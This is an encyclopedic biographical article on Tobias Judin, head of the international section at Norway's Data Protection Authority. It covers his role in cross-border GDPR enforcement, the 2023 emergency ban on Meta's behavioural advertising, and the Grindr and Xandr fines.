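# Tobias Judin: career and public work at Norway's Data Protection Authority

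## Education, posts and duties at Datatilsynet

Tobias Judin heads the international section of Datatilsynet, Norway's Data Protection Authority, which enforces the country's privacy law. He also represents Norway on the European Data Protection Board, where European privacy authorities agree on how to interpret their shared law. Outside Norway he is known mainly for speaking for the agency in its cases against the dating app Grindr and against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. He still held the post on 1 November 2026, when Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* quoted him as section head.

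Judin heads the Datatilsynet section that handles cross-border cases. Reuters and AFP do not normally call section heads at small Norwegian agencies, but they quote him because some thirty countries enforce the same privacy law against the same few companies, so a decision in Oslo can affect the others. In August 2023, when Datatilsynet was about to start fining Meta one million kroner a day, a Reuters report in The New Daily (2023) explained that Norway could refer its decision to the European Data Protection Board, which might extend it to the rest of Europe.

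### Datatilsynet and the law it enforces

Datatilsynet, which has the same name as Denmark's authority, dates from 1980. It had 65 employees at the end of 2025, including twelve students working a quarter of full time, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*. The agency is independent, and the government may not instruct it in individual cases or in its professional work, according to *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), a report to parliament from the digitalisation ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet. The ministry handles administration and passes the agency's annual report on to parliament.

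Most of the agency's work differs greatly from the cases Judin is known for. It registered 5,532 new cases in 2025, up from 3,118 in 2019, and complaints from private individuals rose from 902 to 1,848 in a single year. It imposed only two one-off fines in 2025, one of them on a municipality. The digitalisation ministry attributes the low number of sanctions to the caseload. It says that imposing a sanction takes more work than just finding that someone broke the rules, and that the agency has avoided sanctions where it could.

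The main law Datatilsynet applies is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in the EU on 25 May 2018 (Kommunal- og moderniseringsdepartementet, *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapporter for 2018*, 2019). Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which joins the EU countries with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein in one market under largely common rules. The GDPR became part of the EEA agreement in 2018. Datatilsynet therefore applies the same text as the French and Irish authorities and sits with them on the European Board, but has no vote there.

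Under the GDPR an organisation needs a legal basis for anything it does with personal data. Judin gave a short account of the idea in a 2022 interview, Computer Weekly's *Four years into GDPR, Norway hopes for safer data transfer to US*. A company that wants to share someone's data can rely on that person's consent, for example. It can show that the sharing is necessary to provide the service. Or it can point to a legitimate interest of its own, if that interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. For data about health, religion, ethnicity, political views, sexual orientation or sex life the bar is higher, and the company would normally need explicit consent. (Grindr's fine concerned data of this kind.)

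### Education and chronology

Judin is "a lawyer, technologist and sinologist by education" (a sinologist is a specialist in China). His official biographies all use this exact phrase. They appear in the University of Bergen's *GDPR enforcement in practice and the road ahead*, the announcement of a guest lecture in February 2023; CPDP's *Tobias Judin*, an undated speaker's page for a privacy conference; and *Tobias Judin*, a speaker's page for another conference in May 2025. The identical wording probably comes from one original text, so the three pages count for little more than one source.

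None of them includes a degree, a university or a year of graduation. "Technologist" could cover anything from a full degree in computing to something much shorter. The biographies are equally bare on the career: they list no earlier employer and no earlier post at Datatilsynet. No source has turned up for the year he joined the agency or the date he became head of section. What remains is a series of dated appearances:

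- 15 March 2021: the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Submission on the advance notification of an administrative fine* (2021), a letter to Datatilsynet about the Grindr case, has "Att. Tobias Judin" in its address. It gives him no title. This is the earliest dated trace found.
- 15 December 2021: The Nomad Today quotes him on the Grindr fine as head of the authority's international department. No earlier dated use of the title has turned up, but this is not a start date. He may have held the post for weeks or for years by then.
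- 2022: he gives the Computer Weekly interview as head of the international section.
- 13 February 2023: he lectures on GDPR enforcement to law students in Bergen. The biography for the lecture adds a second post, co-chair of an international working group on enforcement.
- 8 August 2023: AFP and Reuters quote him on the daily fine against Meta.
- May 2025: he appears on conference panels, still as head of international affairs and still as co-chair.
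- 1 November 2026: Digi.no quotes him as head of the international section.

That makes almost five years in the same post at the least.

### The post

Judin's Norwegian title is *seksjonssjef* (section head). English-language sources variously call Judin head of the international section, the international department or international affairs, but the biographies list nearly the same duties: international cooperation, cross-border cases and transfers of personal data abroad.

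Datatilsynet took part in about 150 meetings under the European Board in 2025, according to the digitalisation ministry. It also belongs to a Nordic group, a working group on technology, an enforcement network and an OECD expert group on AI, data and privacy. Judin shares this work with colleagues. Luca Tosoni, a lawyer who used to work in the same department, also represented the agency at Board meetings, according to *Luca Tosoni*, a profile by Schjødt, the law firm that later hired him.

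A cross-border case affects people or companies in several EEA countries. One authority leads it, normally the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment, and the authorities of the other affected countries take part as "concerned" authorities. In 2025 Datatilsynet was a concerned authority in 381 such cases. It led 50, up from 17 the year before, but 26 of the 50 were complaints about a single practice, the gym chain SATS photographing all its members. Because Norway mostly joins cases that other countries lead, much of the job consists of persuading other authorities.

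Judin's post is one level below the director. In 2024 Datatilsynet abolished a layer of management, the legal department, and put its four legal sections directly under the director. Since 1 September 2024 the leadership group has had nine members: the director, the heads of five sections (including the international section), the legal director, and the directors of communications and administration. The ministry lists the members by post and names only the director, but Judin's post includes a seat in the group.

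Some press reports have overstated Judin's position. TechRadar's *Grindr hit with major fine for sharing user data without consent* described him as the person "who leads Norway's Data Protection Authority", but Bjørn Erik Thon was the director when the fine was issued in December 2021. Line Coll took over on 1 August 2022 for a six-year term and signed the annual report for 2025. AFP gave Judin's title correctly in The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023), as did Reuters. The mistake makes the authority's decisions look like Judin's own. He does not run the agency, but he explains its decisions in public and his section works on them.

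### Data transfers to the United States

The third duty, transfers abroad, has produced the clearest record of Judin's own reasoning, and it needs some background.

The GDPR lets personal data leave the EEA only if it stays protected. The easiest route is an adequacy decision, which *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) defines as a formal finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Data can then flow there without extra safeguards. Without such a decision, companies mostly use standard contract clauses, in which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data to the European standard.

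In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice disrupted both routes with a judgment known as Schrems II, after Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy activist whose complaint against Facebook led to the case. The court struck down Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision for the United States, as it had its predecessor, Safe Harbor. It objected mainly to American surveillance law, above all Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the country. The court found that the law did not limit this collection to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it.

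The contract clauses remained valid, but a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency, so the sender of the data must check whether the receiving country's law lets the authorities override the contract. If it does, the sender must add effective safeguards, such as encryption to which the recipient has no key, or stop the transfer if no safeguard works. This was awkward for any public body that kept its email and documents with an American cloud provider.

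Norway's Digitalisation Agency, Digdir, wrote guidance on how to deal with the Schrems II ruling. Datatilsynet objected to the guidance, and Judin explained why in a set of slides, *Datatilsynets syn på Schrems II*. The slides are undated but later than June 2022. They do not name an audience, though Digdir hosts them on its website.

By Judin's account the two agencies had been talking since January 2021 and had agreed that Digdir would not produce competing guidance. Digdir then made several attempts to find ways of carrying on with cloud services as before. It issued a new version in June 2022 without the changes that Datatilsynet had asked for, and that version assured readers that its working group did not disagree with Datatilsynet. Judin thought it did, and listed the points. Several are questions that anyone buying cloud services had to answer:

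- May the sender weigh how likely it is that a foreign authority will actually ask for the data (a "risk-based approach"), or is it enough that the law allows it?
- Does it help to store the data in Europe, if the provider reserves the right to make exceptions?
- What counts as a transfer in the first place?

Judin's main argument in the slides is about who bears the risk, and he does not argue each of these points separately. He wrote that Digdir's guidance was for organisations willing and prepared to challenge Europe's privacy authorities in court, but that it did not make this clear enough. A municipality that followed it in good faith could face sanctions, even where a lawful solution had been within reach. He also thought that creative readings of the law made for cloud services could set precedents elsewhere and weaken privacy in general.

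The GDPR is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere, so the European Data Protection Board issues guidelines to settle differences among the "32+" possible perspectives. Judin conceded that the guidelines had been controversial from the first day and were only indicative. But he thought they were hard to depart from without weightier legal sources, and more flexible than many people had assumed. On one slide he asks whether Norway is now to interpret EU law differently from everyone else. The choice was partly between a convenient Norwegian reading and one that would hold up abroad, where Judin's section has to defend Norwegian readings. The slides give only one side of the dispute, and Digdir might well describe the talks differently.

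Judin told Computer Weekly that sending personal data to the United States was "problematic", and that using American providers that stored it in Europe might be too, since they remained under US jurisdiction. He said Norway was "not willing to lower our level of data protection" for American services. He did not object to surveillance laws as such, and pointed out that Europe has them too. But he wanted the US to limit access to data to what is necessary and proportionate, and to provide effective legal remedies and independent oversight. Negotiators were then working on a successor to Privacy Shield, and he expected a new executive order and a new body to hear complaints from Europeans.

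Both came in October 2022. On 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers American companies that sign up to its rules. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Judin's 2022 warning is therefore out of date for transfers to companies that have signed up.

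That may change. The framework depends partly on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to hold companies to their promises, and in 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC may no longer be independent of the president. Schrems's organisation, noyb, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transfers. *Datentransfers in die USA* (Rath, 2026) reports that Schrems announced a lawsuit in July to stop them. But *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on 19 November that representatives of both the Commission and the US Department of Commerce saw no threat to the framework's validity. These officials also run the framework, so their confidence is not strong evidence of how a court would rule.

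Judin sat on a panel about cross-border transfers in May 2025, but no statement by him on the Supreme Court's ruling has turned up.

### The Global Privacy Assembly

The biographies of February 2023 and May 2025 both list Judin's other known post, as a co-chair of the Global Privacy Assembly's International Enforcement Working Group. The Assembly is the largest worldwide association of data protection authorities and is outside Europe's legal system. It cannot fine anyone or bind its members, so its working groups rely on members acting together. The biographies do not give the date he took the post, and there is no record of whether he still holds it.

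The group's work includes a joint statement on data scraping, the automated copying of personal information from websites, which Datatilsynet and eleven other authorities published in August 2023. They told social media companies that privacy law generally still protects personal information that anyone can see online, and that the companies have a duty to protect their users from unlawful scraping. Judin's part in the drafting is not on record.

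## Work in the European Data Protection Board and the Meta case

In July 2023 Datatilsynet banned Meta from using Norwegians' online behaviour to target advertising at them, although Ireland's authority was in charge of cases against Meta. Judin defended the ban in public. Within four months it had led to a ban across the EEA, but an appeals board later found that the daily fine meant to enforce the Norwegian ban was unlawful. Both outcomes resulted from the rules for cross-border cases and Norway's unusual position within them.

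### How a cross-border case runs

Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is its lead authority. If someone in Oslo complains about Facebook, the Irish authority normally investigates and writes a draft decision, which it sends to the authorities of the other affected countries. They have four weeks to object and must give reasons. The lead authority can then revise its draft. If it rejects the objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

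The dispute that led up to the Norwegian ban went through all these stages. Schrems's organisation noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland's draft decisions followed in 2021, and ten authorities objected to them, according to the lawyers Hill and Hunt (2023). According to SCL's *EDPB comments on DPC decisions in Facebook and Instagram cases* (2023), the objections concerned Meta's legal basis for behavioural advertising, the GDPR's general principles, and Ireland's proposed fines and other measures. The European Board ruled on 5 December 2022, and Ireland announced its final decisions in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

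The system spares a company from thirty parallel investigations, but it also means that everyone has to wait for the lead authority. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights may, in exceptional circumstances, act at once without the usual procedure. Its measures apply only in its own country and for three months at most. If it thinks permanent measures are urgently needed, it can ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision.

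### Norway's standing in the Board

Norway can take part in almost all of the European Data Protection Board's work. The terms are in *Council Decision (EU) 2018/893* (2018), which sets out the EU's position on bringing the GDPR into the EEA agreement. The authorities of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the lead-authority system and the Board's procedures with the same rights and duties as EU authorities. They sit in its sub-groups and have access to its information systems. However, they cannot vote or serve as chair or deputy chair, and the Board records their positions separately.

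The Board's decisions bind the data protection authorities of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, although EU bodies do not normally give orders to authorities in those countries. In a declaration attached to the decision that brought the GDPR into the EEA Agreement, the parties noted this "direct binding effect" and added that it should set no precedent for bringing other EU laws into the EEA. Datatilsynet can object to a draft decision from the Irish authority, start an emergency case and ask for a binding decision. When the Board decides, Datatilsynet's representatives can argue their case but not vote.

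Judin and colleagues such as Tosoni both argued for Norway, and no account has been found of who spoke for the country in the Meta case. Judin's statements to journalists are much better documented.

### The ban of July 2023

Meta had originally treated behavioural advertising as part of the personalised service it was contracted to provide to users. The Irish decisions rejected that, and Meta switched to another legal basis, legitimate interest, which also does not require consent. On 4 July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice weakened this basis too, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent.

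Datatilsynet issued its ban ten days later, on 14 July, and announced it on 17 July. The ban covered only users in Norway and was to apply from 4 August for three months, or until Meta could show that it complied with the law. If Meta disobeyed, it risked a coercive fine of up to one million kroner a day. Meta could still advertise, but according to MediaPost's *Norwegian Court Upholds Order Requiring Meta To Obtain Consent For Behavioral Targeting*, it had to get users' consent or stop showing them advertising based on their online activity or general location.

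In the agency's announcement, reprinted by the website PogoWasRight, Judin said that the ban on Meta's way of doing business was not a ban on Facebook or Instagram. He said its purpose was to let people in Norway use the platforms securely and with their rights intact. At the time, 82% of Norwegian adults used Facebook and 65% used Instagram.

Judin was blunter with Reuters, saying it was "so clear that this is illegal that we need to intervene now" and that the agency could not wait any longer (The Star, *Norway regulator to fine Meta over privacy breaches*, 2023). Meta replied that it would review the decision and that there would be no immediate effect on its services.

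Judin had good grounds for calling the practice illegal, since two legal bases for it had already been rejected. His claim that the case was urgent, as Article 66 also requires, is harder to defend because Meta had been targeting advertising in this way for years. One can argue that a breach does not become less urgent with time, particularly when the ordinary procedure has finished and the company has responded by changing its legal argument. Still, urgency was the obvious point on which to attack the decision, and Meta did so in court.

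In an email to AFP in August, Judin called Meta's advertising "intrusive surveillance" that affected users' freedom of information as well as their data protection. He mentioned young people, the elderly and people with cognitive disabilities as vulnerable groups on the platforms, and said the agency was also concerned that Meta might be using sensitive data for advertising.

### The daily fine and the Oslo court

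Meta made its main concession just before the ban took effect. At the start of August it said that it intended to ask users in the EU, the EEA and Switzerland for consent before targeting advertising at them. This was roughly what Datatilsynet wanted, except that Meta had not stopped in the meantime. Judin told AFP that it was a "positive change", but that Meta was still processing personal data unlawfully "in the interim". (The Local, which carried the AFP report, has European regulators rejecting legitimate interest in January. What they rejected then was the contract argument.)

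On 7 August Datatilsynet decided to impose the fine at the full rate of one million kroner a day from 14 August. Judin explained that Meta had not yet complied with the ban. Meta replied that it had already committed to asking for consent. Datatilsynet objected that it remained unclear when and how this would happen, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta fined $94,000 a day for breaking GDPR rules in Norway* (2023).

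The fine could run until the ban expired on 3 November. That was 82 days, counting both the first and the last, so the fine could total at most NOK 82 million. The law firm DAC Beachcroft (2023) similarly put the total at about €7 million. The sum was small for a company of Meta's size, and Meta was probably more worried that other countries would follow Norway.

Meta asked the Oslo District Court for a temporary injunction, which would have suspended the decision. Judin said that the agency had expected a legal challenge, but that Meta "has no grounds for requesting a temporary injunction", as IAPP's *Meta challenges Norway DPA's targeted advertising decision* reported from Norwegian public broadcasting. The court heard the case in late August. Among other things, Meta argued that:

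- the decision was invalid because Datatilsynet had not given notice of it beforehand
- Datatilsynet had no legal basis for using the emergency procedure.

The court rejected these arguments on 6 September, according to a statement from Datatilsynet. The agency's director, Line Coll, called the ruling "a big victory for people's data protection rights". Meta said it was disappointed and would consider its next steps, and again pointed to its plan to ask for consent.

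Judin's prediction about the injunction was right, but the court's refusal to grant it did not finally settle whether the decision was lawful. Meta had also filed an administrative complaint, and on 25 October it brought a full case against the daily fine in the same court. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, expected a trial in 2024. No judgment in that case has been found.

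### From a Norwegian ban to a European one

The ban was due to expire on 3 November, and Datatilsynet could not extend it alone. On 26 September it asked the European Data Protection Board to order final measures for the whole EEA.

Press reports are confusing about this step. Reuters wrote in July that Datatilsynet had already referred the matter to the Board, which could make the fine permanent. But in September, after the court ruling, the agency was still considering a referral. Reuters may have heard about the notice that an authority must immediately give the Board when it uses Article 66. IAPP's *Norway DPA seeks binding decision against Meta's alleged behavioral advertising* called the request an appeal to uphold the penalty. But Datatilsynet wanted to make the ban permanent, not the fine, which rested on Norwegian law and would not have extended to other countries.

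The Board agreed on 27 October, one week before the Norwegian ban ran out. It instructed the Irish authority to take final measures within two weeks and to ban Meta from processing personal data for behavioural advertising across the EEA on the basis of contract or legitimate interest. The ban was to take effect one week after the Irish authority notified Meta, according to the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data* (2023). The Irish authority adopted its decision on 10 November, the last day allowed.

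Datatilsynet got the decision it had asked for, although it had no vote on the Board and had to persuade the authorities that did. The earlier dispute had made this easier. The Board had already ruled against the contract argument in December 2022, and the Court of Justice had since dealt with legitimate interest, so the Norwegians were mostly asking their colleagues to enforce conclusions they already shared. Datatilsynet's new claim was that enforcement could not wait for the Irish authority.

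Judin later discussed the case on the podcast Serious Privacy, in the episode *Norway is Nuts about Meta*. The programme notes list his background as "law and informatics", which is slightly more specific than "technologist", the term used in his official biographies.

### What became of the fine

Meta and its Norwegian subsidiary, Facebook Norway, complained to Personvernnemnda, the Privacy Appeals Board, which hears appeals against Datatilsynet's decisions except in cross-border cases under the GDPR's special procedures. The board therefore could not review the ban. The companies accepted this but wanted the board to say whether they could complain to the ministry instead. The board declined to say, and noted that they could take the ban to court.

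Datatilsynet had imposed the daily fine under section 29 of Norway's own Personal Data Act, which lets it impose coercive fines on those who disobey its orders. The Appeals Board annulled the fine on 20 June 2024. According to Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), the question was whether section 29 covered an emergency order in a cross-border case. The Appeals Board found nothing in the preparatory works (the documents in which Norwegian lawmakers explain a bill, and to which Norwegian lawyers give considerable weight) to suggest that the ministry had meant it to.

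The Appeals Board also pointed to gaps in the law. A company can normally appeal against a coercive fine, but the board had no power to review the order behind this one. If the ministry had intended such fines, the board would have expected it to settle who could hear an appeal and under what rules, but the ministry had not done so. The state also needs clear legal authority before it imposes a burden of this kind. The board therefore read section 29 as covering only cases that do not cross borders.

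The Appeals Board ruled against Datatilsynet on its powers, but did not find that Meta's advertising had been lawful or that there had been no emergency. Digital Policy Alert's *Norway* reports that the ban remained in effect after the ruling. This can only refer to the European ban, because the Norwegian one had expired seven months earlier.

There is no record of whether Meta had paid any of the fine before the annulment. The only final sums on record are the legal costs that the Appeals Board awarded to Meta's Irish company and Facebook Norway, NOK 1,911,936.30 each, or about NOK 3.8 million together. The Board considered it understandable that they had hired lawyers and argued the case broadly, given its complexity and the amount of money at stake.

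After the ruling, Datatilsynet could still issue an emergency ban against a multinational company, but it could not use daily fines to enforce it. In October 2024 the Appeals Board raised the question of such fines with the Ministry of Justice, which was reviewing the Personal Data Act.

### Pay or consent

The European ban covered two legal bases but still allowed Meta to rely on a third, consent. The way Meta asked for consent led to the next dispute. From November 2023, users in the EEA had to agree to behavioural advertising, pay for a subscription without advertising, or stop using the platforms. The subscription cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone.

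Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and it is debatable whether someone gives it freely when refusing costs over a hundred euros a year. Meta relied on the same judgment that had rejected its previous argument. In it, the Court of Justice had written that users who refuse must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", which Meta took as approval of a subscription. Critics could reply that the court had not found a fee necessary in Meta's case or said what fee would be appropriate. In Norway, the lawyers Conley, Alhaug and Myhr asked in *Personvern* whether privacy is now a right that people must pay for, and thought the model seemed to raise several problems.

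Judin had welcomed the move to consent in August, before Meta explained how it would ask users for it. In January 2024 Datatilsynet joined the Dutch and Hamburg authorities in requesting an opinion from the European Data Protection Board on "consent or pay" models. Any authority can request an opinion when a question matters in more than one country. The next month the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) filed its *Complaint to Datatilsynet under Article 77(1)* (2024) against Meta.

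The Board issued its opinion in April 2024, concluding that large online platforms will in most cases not get valid consent if they offer only a choice between behavioural advertising and a fee. It advised them to consider a third, free option with advertising that uses less personal data or none. This was close to what the critics wanted, but "in most cases" left room for exceptions. The opinion also dealt with large platforms in general and, unlike the urgent decision of 2023, did not order any action.

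The strongest pressure on Meta then came from the European Commission. In November 2024 the company cut its prices and added a free version with "less personalized ads". In April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million over the original choice between paying and consenting. The fine was imposed under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, which Datatilsynet does not enforce. Meta then agreed to give users in the EU a new choice from January 2026, between fully personalised advertising and advertising based on less data. No decision by Datatilsynet on the Consumer Council's complaint has been found.

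The argument has also spread to newspapers in Norway. At the end of May 2026, the media group Schibsted began charging readers of its regional papers who did not want to be tracked. The Consumer Council and noyb complained on 3 June, arguing that consent given on these terms is not voluntary. Two weeks later Datatilsynet, which had by then received more than 30 complaints and 100 enquiries, opened an inspection and ordered Schibsted to document how its model complied with the law, according to Digi.no's *Datatilsynet åpner tilsyn med Schibsted* (2026). Schibsted denies breaking the law and says its users have the same protection whichever option they choose. The 2024 opinion does not settle the case because it was about large online platforms, and a regional newspaper has far fewer readers than Facebook and less data about them.

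## The Grindr fine and public criticism of technology companies

In December 2021 Datatilsynet, which had no lead authority to wait for, fined the American dating app Grindr NOK 65 million for giving users' data to advertising companies without valid consent. An appeals board and two courts have since upheld the fine in full. Judin spoke for the agency when it announced the fine but did not sign the decision. In October 2026 the agency imposed a larger fine on Xandr, an advertising company that had handled some of the same data, and Judin signed that decision with the director.

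### Why Norway could decide alone

The lead-authority system applies only to companies with an establishment in the EEA. Grindr told the agency in May 2020 that it had no offices or employees there. It did have a representative in Ireland, as the GDPR requires of many foreign companies, but a representative does not count as an establishment. The agency therefore concluded that it could handle the complaints itself. Datatilsynet's *Administrative fine* (2021), the full text of the decision, contains this reasoning.

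The agency could protect only users in Norway, and it considered only them when it set the fine. Other countries could still act. A company without a European office thus avoids the slow cross-border procedure but risks a separate fine in every EEA country, as the Borgarting Court of Appeal later confirmed, according to PPC Land. The case also followed the ordinary Norwegian appeals process, so the Privacy Appeals Board could review all of it, which it could not do with the ban on Meta.

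### The complaints and the data

The Norwegian Consumer Council filed three complaints against Grindr on 14 January 2020 with noyb, on behalf of one user. The security firm mnemonic had tested the app for the Council and found that it sent data to several advertising companies, whose software was built into the app. The data included the user's IP address, GPS location, age and gender, details of the phone, and the name or ID of the app. They also included an advertising ID, a code from the phone's operating system that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps.

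An advertising company could use this data to track one person and know that they were on Grindr, even without their name. The data could also reach many other companies. One recipient, Twitter's MoPub, listed more than 160 partners. One of those partners, AppNexus (later renamed Xandr), reserved the right to share data with 4,000 partners of its own.

### Why the consent was invalid

Grindr said its users had consented. A new user saw the whole privacy policy, pressed "Proceed", and then had to choose between "Accept" and "Cancel". Anyone who pressed "Cancel" could not register.

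Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Datatilsynet found that Grindr met none of these requirements, largely because users had to accept the whole policy at once. One version of the policy listed 25 purposes, and an earlier one ran to 3,793 words. Users could not share the data the app needed to show nearby profiles without also letting advertisers have it.

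Grindr said users could opt out by turning off personalised advertising in their phone's settings or by buying the paid version, which had no third-party advertising and cost about a dollar a day. But users could buy the paid version only after accepting the policy, and the app started sharing data as soon as they did. The phone setting affected every app on the phone. In some cases Grindr still sent the data, with a signal that the user had opted out, and relied on the advertising company to respect that signal.

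### Why using Grindr is sensitive information

Grindr had not shared what users wrote in their profiles about their sexual preferences, so the dispute was about whether the app's name was enough for the stricter rules on sensitive data to apply. Grindr argued that it was not, because users could be gay, bisexual, transgender or simply curious, and the name did not show which.

The agency replied that the law can protect data that does not reveal a particular orientation. Grindr marketed itself to gay, bi, trans and queer people, so telling an advertiser that someone used it strongly indicated that the person belonged to a sexual minority. That could be dangerous, for example, for an asylum seeker who might have to return to a country that persecutes such minorities.

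Grindr also argued that its users had made the information public themselves by creating a profile. The agency disagreed, because the app had no way to search for a particular person and the free version showed only a limited number of profiles, mostly of people nearby. The broadcaster NRK surveyed 500 Norwegian profiles and found that only half showed a face.

### From NOK 100 million to 65 million

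In January 2021 the agency notified Grindr that it intended to fine the company NOK 100 million. It had assumed, based on interviews with Grindr's chief operating officer, that the company's annual turnover was at least $100 million. Grindr then supplied its actual turnover for 2020, which the published decision does not include. On 13 December 2021 the agency reduced the fine to NOK 65 million, citing Grindr's revenue and its efforts to improve its consent procedure.

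Grindr still thought the fine far too high. It said that the agency's previous record fine was NOK 3 million, against the municipality of Bergen, and that no authority in the EEA had imposed a larger GDPR fine relative to a company's turnover. The agency replied that a municipality does not profit from breaking privacy law, and that if fines for companies are too low, they can become "an expense item in their budget". The NOK 65 million fine was about 32% of the €20 million maximum.

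Judin's public role was to explain the decision. The Nomad Today quoted his summary that Grindr had disclosed data for behavioural advertising without a legal basis. The decision ends with the names of the director, Bjørn Erik Thon, and a senior legal adviser, Anders Sæve Obrestad. The Consumer Council had addressed its comments on the case to Judin, so he was probably involved in more than the announcement, but there is no record of what he contributed to the decision.

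### Grindr's defence and the appeals

Grindr appealed on 14 February 2022. In a notice from Datatilsynet, Judin said the case was a priority, but the appeal was complex and could take some time to assess. The agency first had to consider whether to change its own decision. It left the decision unchanged, and the Privacy Appeals Board upheld the fine on 27 September 2023. Grindr sued the state a month later.

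The judgment of the Oslo District Court, Oslo tingrett (2024), gives the fullest account of Grindr's defence. On consent, Grindr argued that users had chosen to download the app, received the information and actively accepted it, and that the company could not be blamed if they did not read it. Grindr also said that it had followed industry practice, that it had started looking for a better solution in June 2019, before anyone complained, and that it had introduced one in April 2020, months before the agency proposed a fine. According to Grindr, even the Appeals Board had expressed "strong doubt" about whether the consent was not specific enough.

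Grindr had also told the agency that the requirement for separate consent for each purpose came from European guidelines, which are not binding. This was a reasonable objection to a large fine, since the law itself should tell companies what they can be punished for. The agency answered that the requirement follows from the words "freely given", read together with the GDPR's preamble, and that the guidelines only explain it. Grindr was right that this required some interpretation, since the preamble is only an aid to reading the law, but users who must accept everything or leave have little freedom under any interpretation.

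Grindr also argued that the rules discriminated against services for sexual minorities. A general dating app's name reveals little about its users, so the app can share the same data under less strict rules. Grindr said this gave an advantage to competitors that do not need to say whom they are for because most people are heterosexual.

On 1 July 2024 the Oslo District Court rejected all of these arguments. It held that a company has no sexual orientation and so cannot invoke the protection against discrimination on that ground, and that an app aimed specifically at heterosexuals would have to follow the same rule. The second point does not fully answer Grindr's argument about competitors, because few apps present themselves that way. But the disadvantage is small, because in the agency's view any app that shares data for this kind of advertising needs valid consent anyway, and the stricter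 rule adds only that the consent must be explicit.

The court also interpreted "sex life" broadly. It considered Grindr mainly an app for people seeking sexual contact, and pointed to profile options such as preferred sexual positions. It relied partly on the July 2023 European judgment against Meta, which held that the protection applies even if the information revealed about someone is wrong. The protection therefore also covers heterosexual people who use Grindr out of curiosity.

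Digi.no's *Sjekkeappen Grindr anker millionbot-dom* reported that Grindr confirmed to NRK that it had appealed but declined to comment further. The Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 21 October 2025. It found that Grindr had acted intentionally, because people acting for the company knew what it shared and had chosen how to ask for consent. The court thought that widespread violations across the industry only strengthened the need for a deterrent, according to PPC Land. It also found that Grindr's assurance that it did not sell personal information for advertising was clearly misleading, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025).

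Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on that date, and no appeal to the Supreme Court has turned up.

### The larger fine against Xandr

Grindr's fine is no longer the agency's largest. On 12 October 2026 Datatilsynet announced a fine of NOK 92 million against Xandr, now part of Microsoft. Digi.no's *Datatilsynet gir Microsoft-selskap rekordbot* (2026) reported that this was the agency's highest ever. Both cases came from the same round of complaints in January 2020 and covered the same period, July 2018 to April 2020.

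Xandr took part in real-time bidding, the automatic auctions that decide which advertisement a person sees. When a user opens an app, potential buyers receive information about that user and bid for the advertising space. Xandr worked for both sellers and buyers in these auctions. It argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for getting consent. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, Datatilsynet held that Xandr shared responsibility for the data and had to check for itself that the consent was valid.

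The decision is dated 2 October and signed by Line Coll and by Judin as head of international, according to Rijo (2026), in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*. His signature makes it very likely that his section handled the case, although Coll was the one who spoke to the press. The agency also found that Xandr had deleted documentation about its use of Grindr data while knowing it was under investigation. It based the fine on Xandr's own revenue, which kept the maximum at €20 million, whereas Microsoft's revenue would have allowed a far higher maximum.

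Microsoft told TV 2 that the case concerned events before it bought Xandr, and that the interpretation of the law had continued to develop since then. Xandr had three weeks to appeal. No record of an appeal has been found.

Commenting on the fine in *Datatilsynet gir rekordbot til adtech-aktør*, the lawyers Rikardsen and Søndersrød (2026) agreed with the agency on the law but pointed out that much of the industry works as Xandr did. The advertiser assumes that the company in the middle has obtained consent, and that company assumes that the app has done so. If each of them must check, these auctions could cost considerably more. The Consumer Council's director, Mette Fossum, went further and found it hard to see how the present system could be lawful at all.

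The agency's delay in the Xandr case is easier to criticise. The case took 2,453 days from complaint to decision. *Norway took 2,453 days on Xandr, then cut the fine* (Rijo, 2026) identifies three periods, totalling 1,702 days, with no recorded step. The agency did not explain these gaps in its decision, and it reduced the fine because of the delay. It may have been waiting for the courts to rule on Grindr's consent, on which the case against Xandr partly depended. Even so, the case took about two years longer than the Irish cases against Meta, whose slowness had helped prompt Norway's emergency ban in 2023.

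### Why so little had changed

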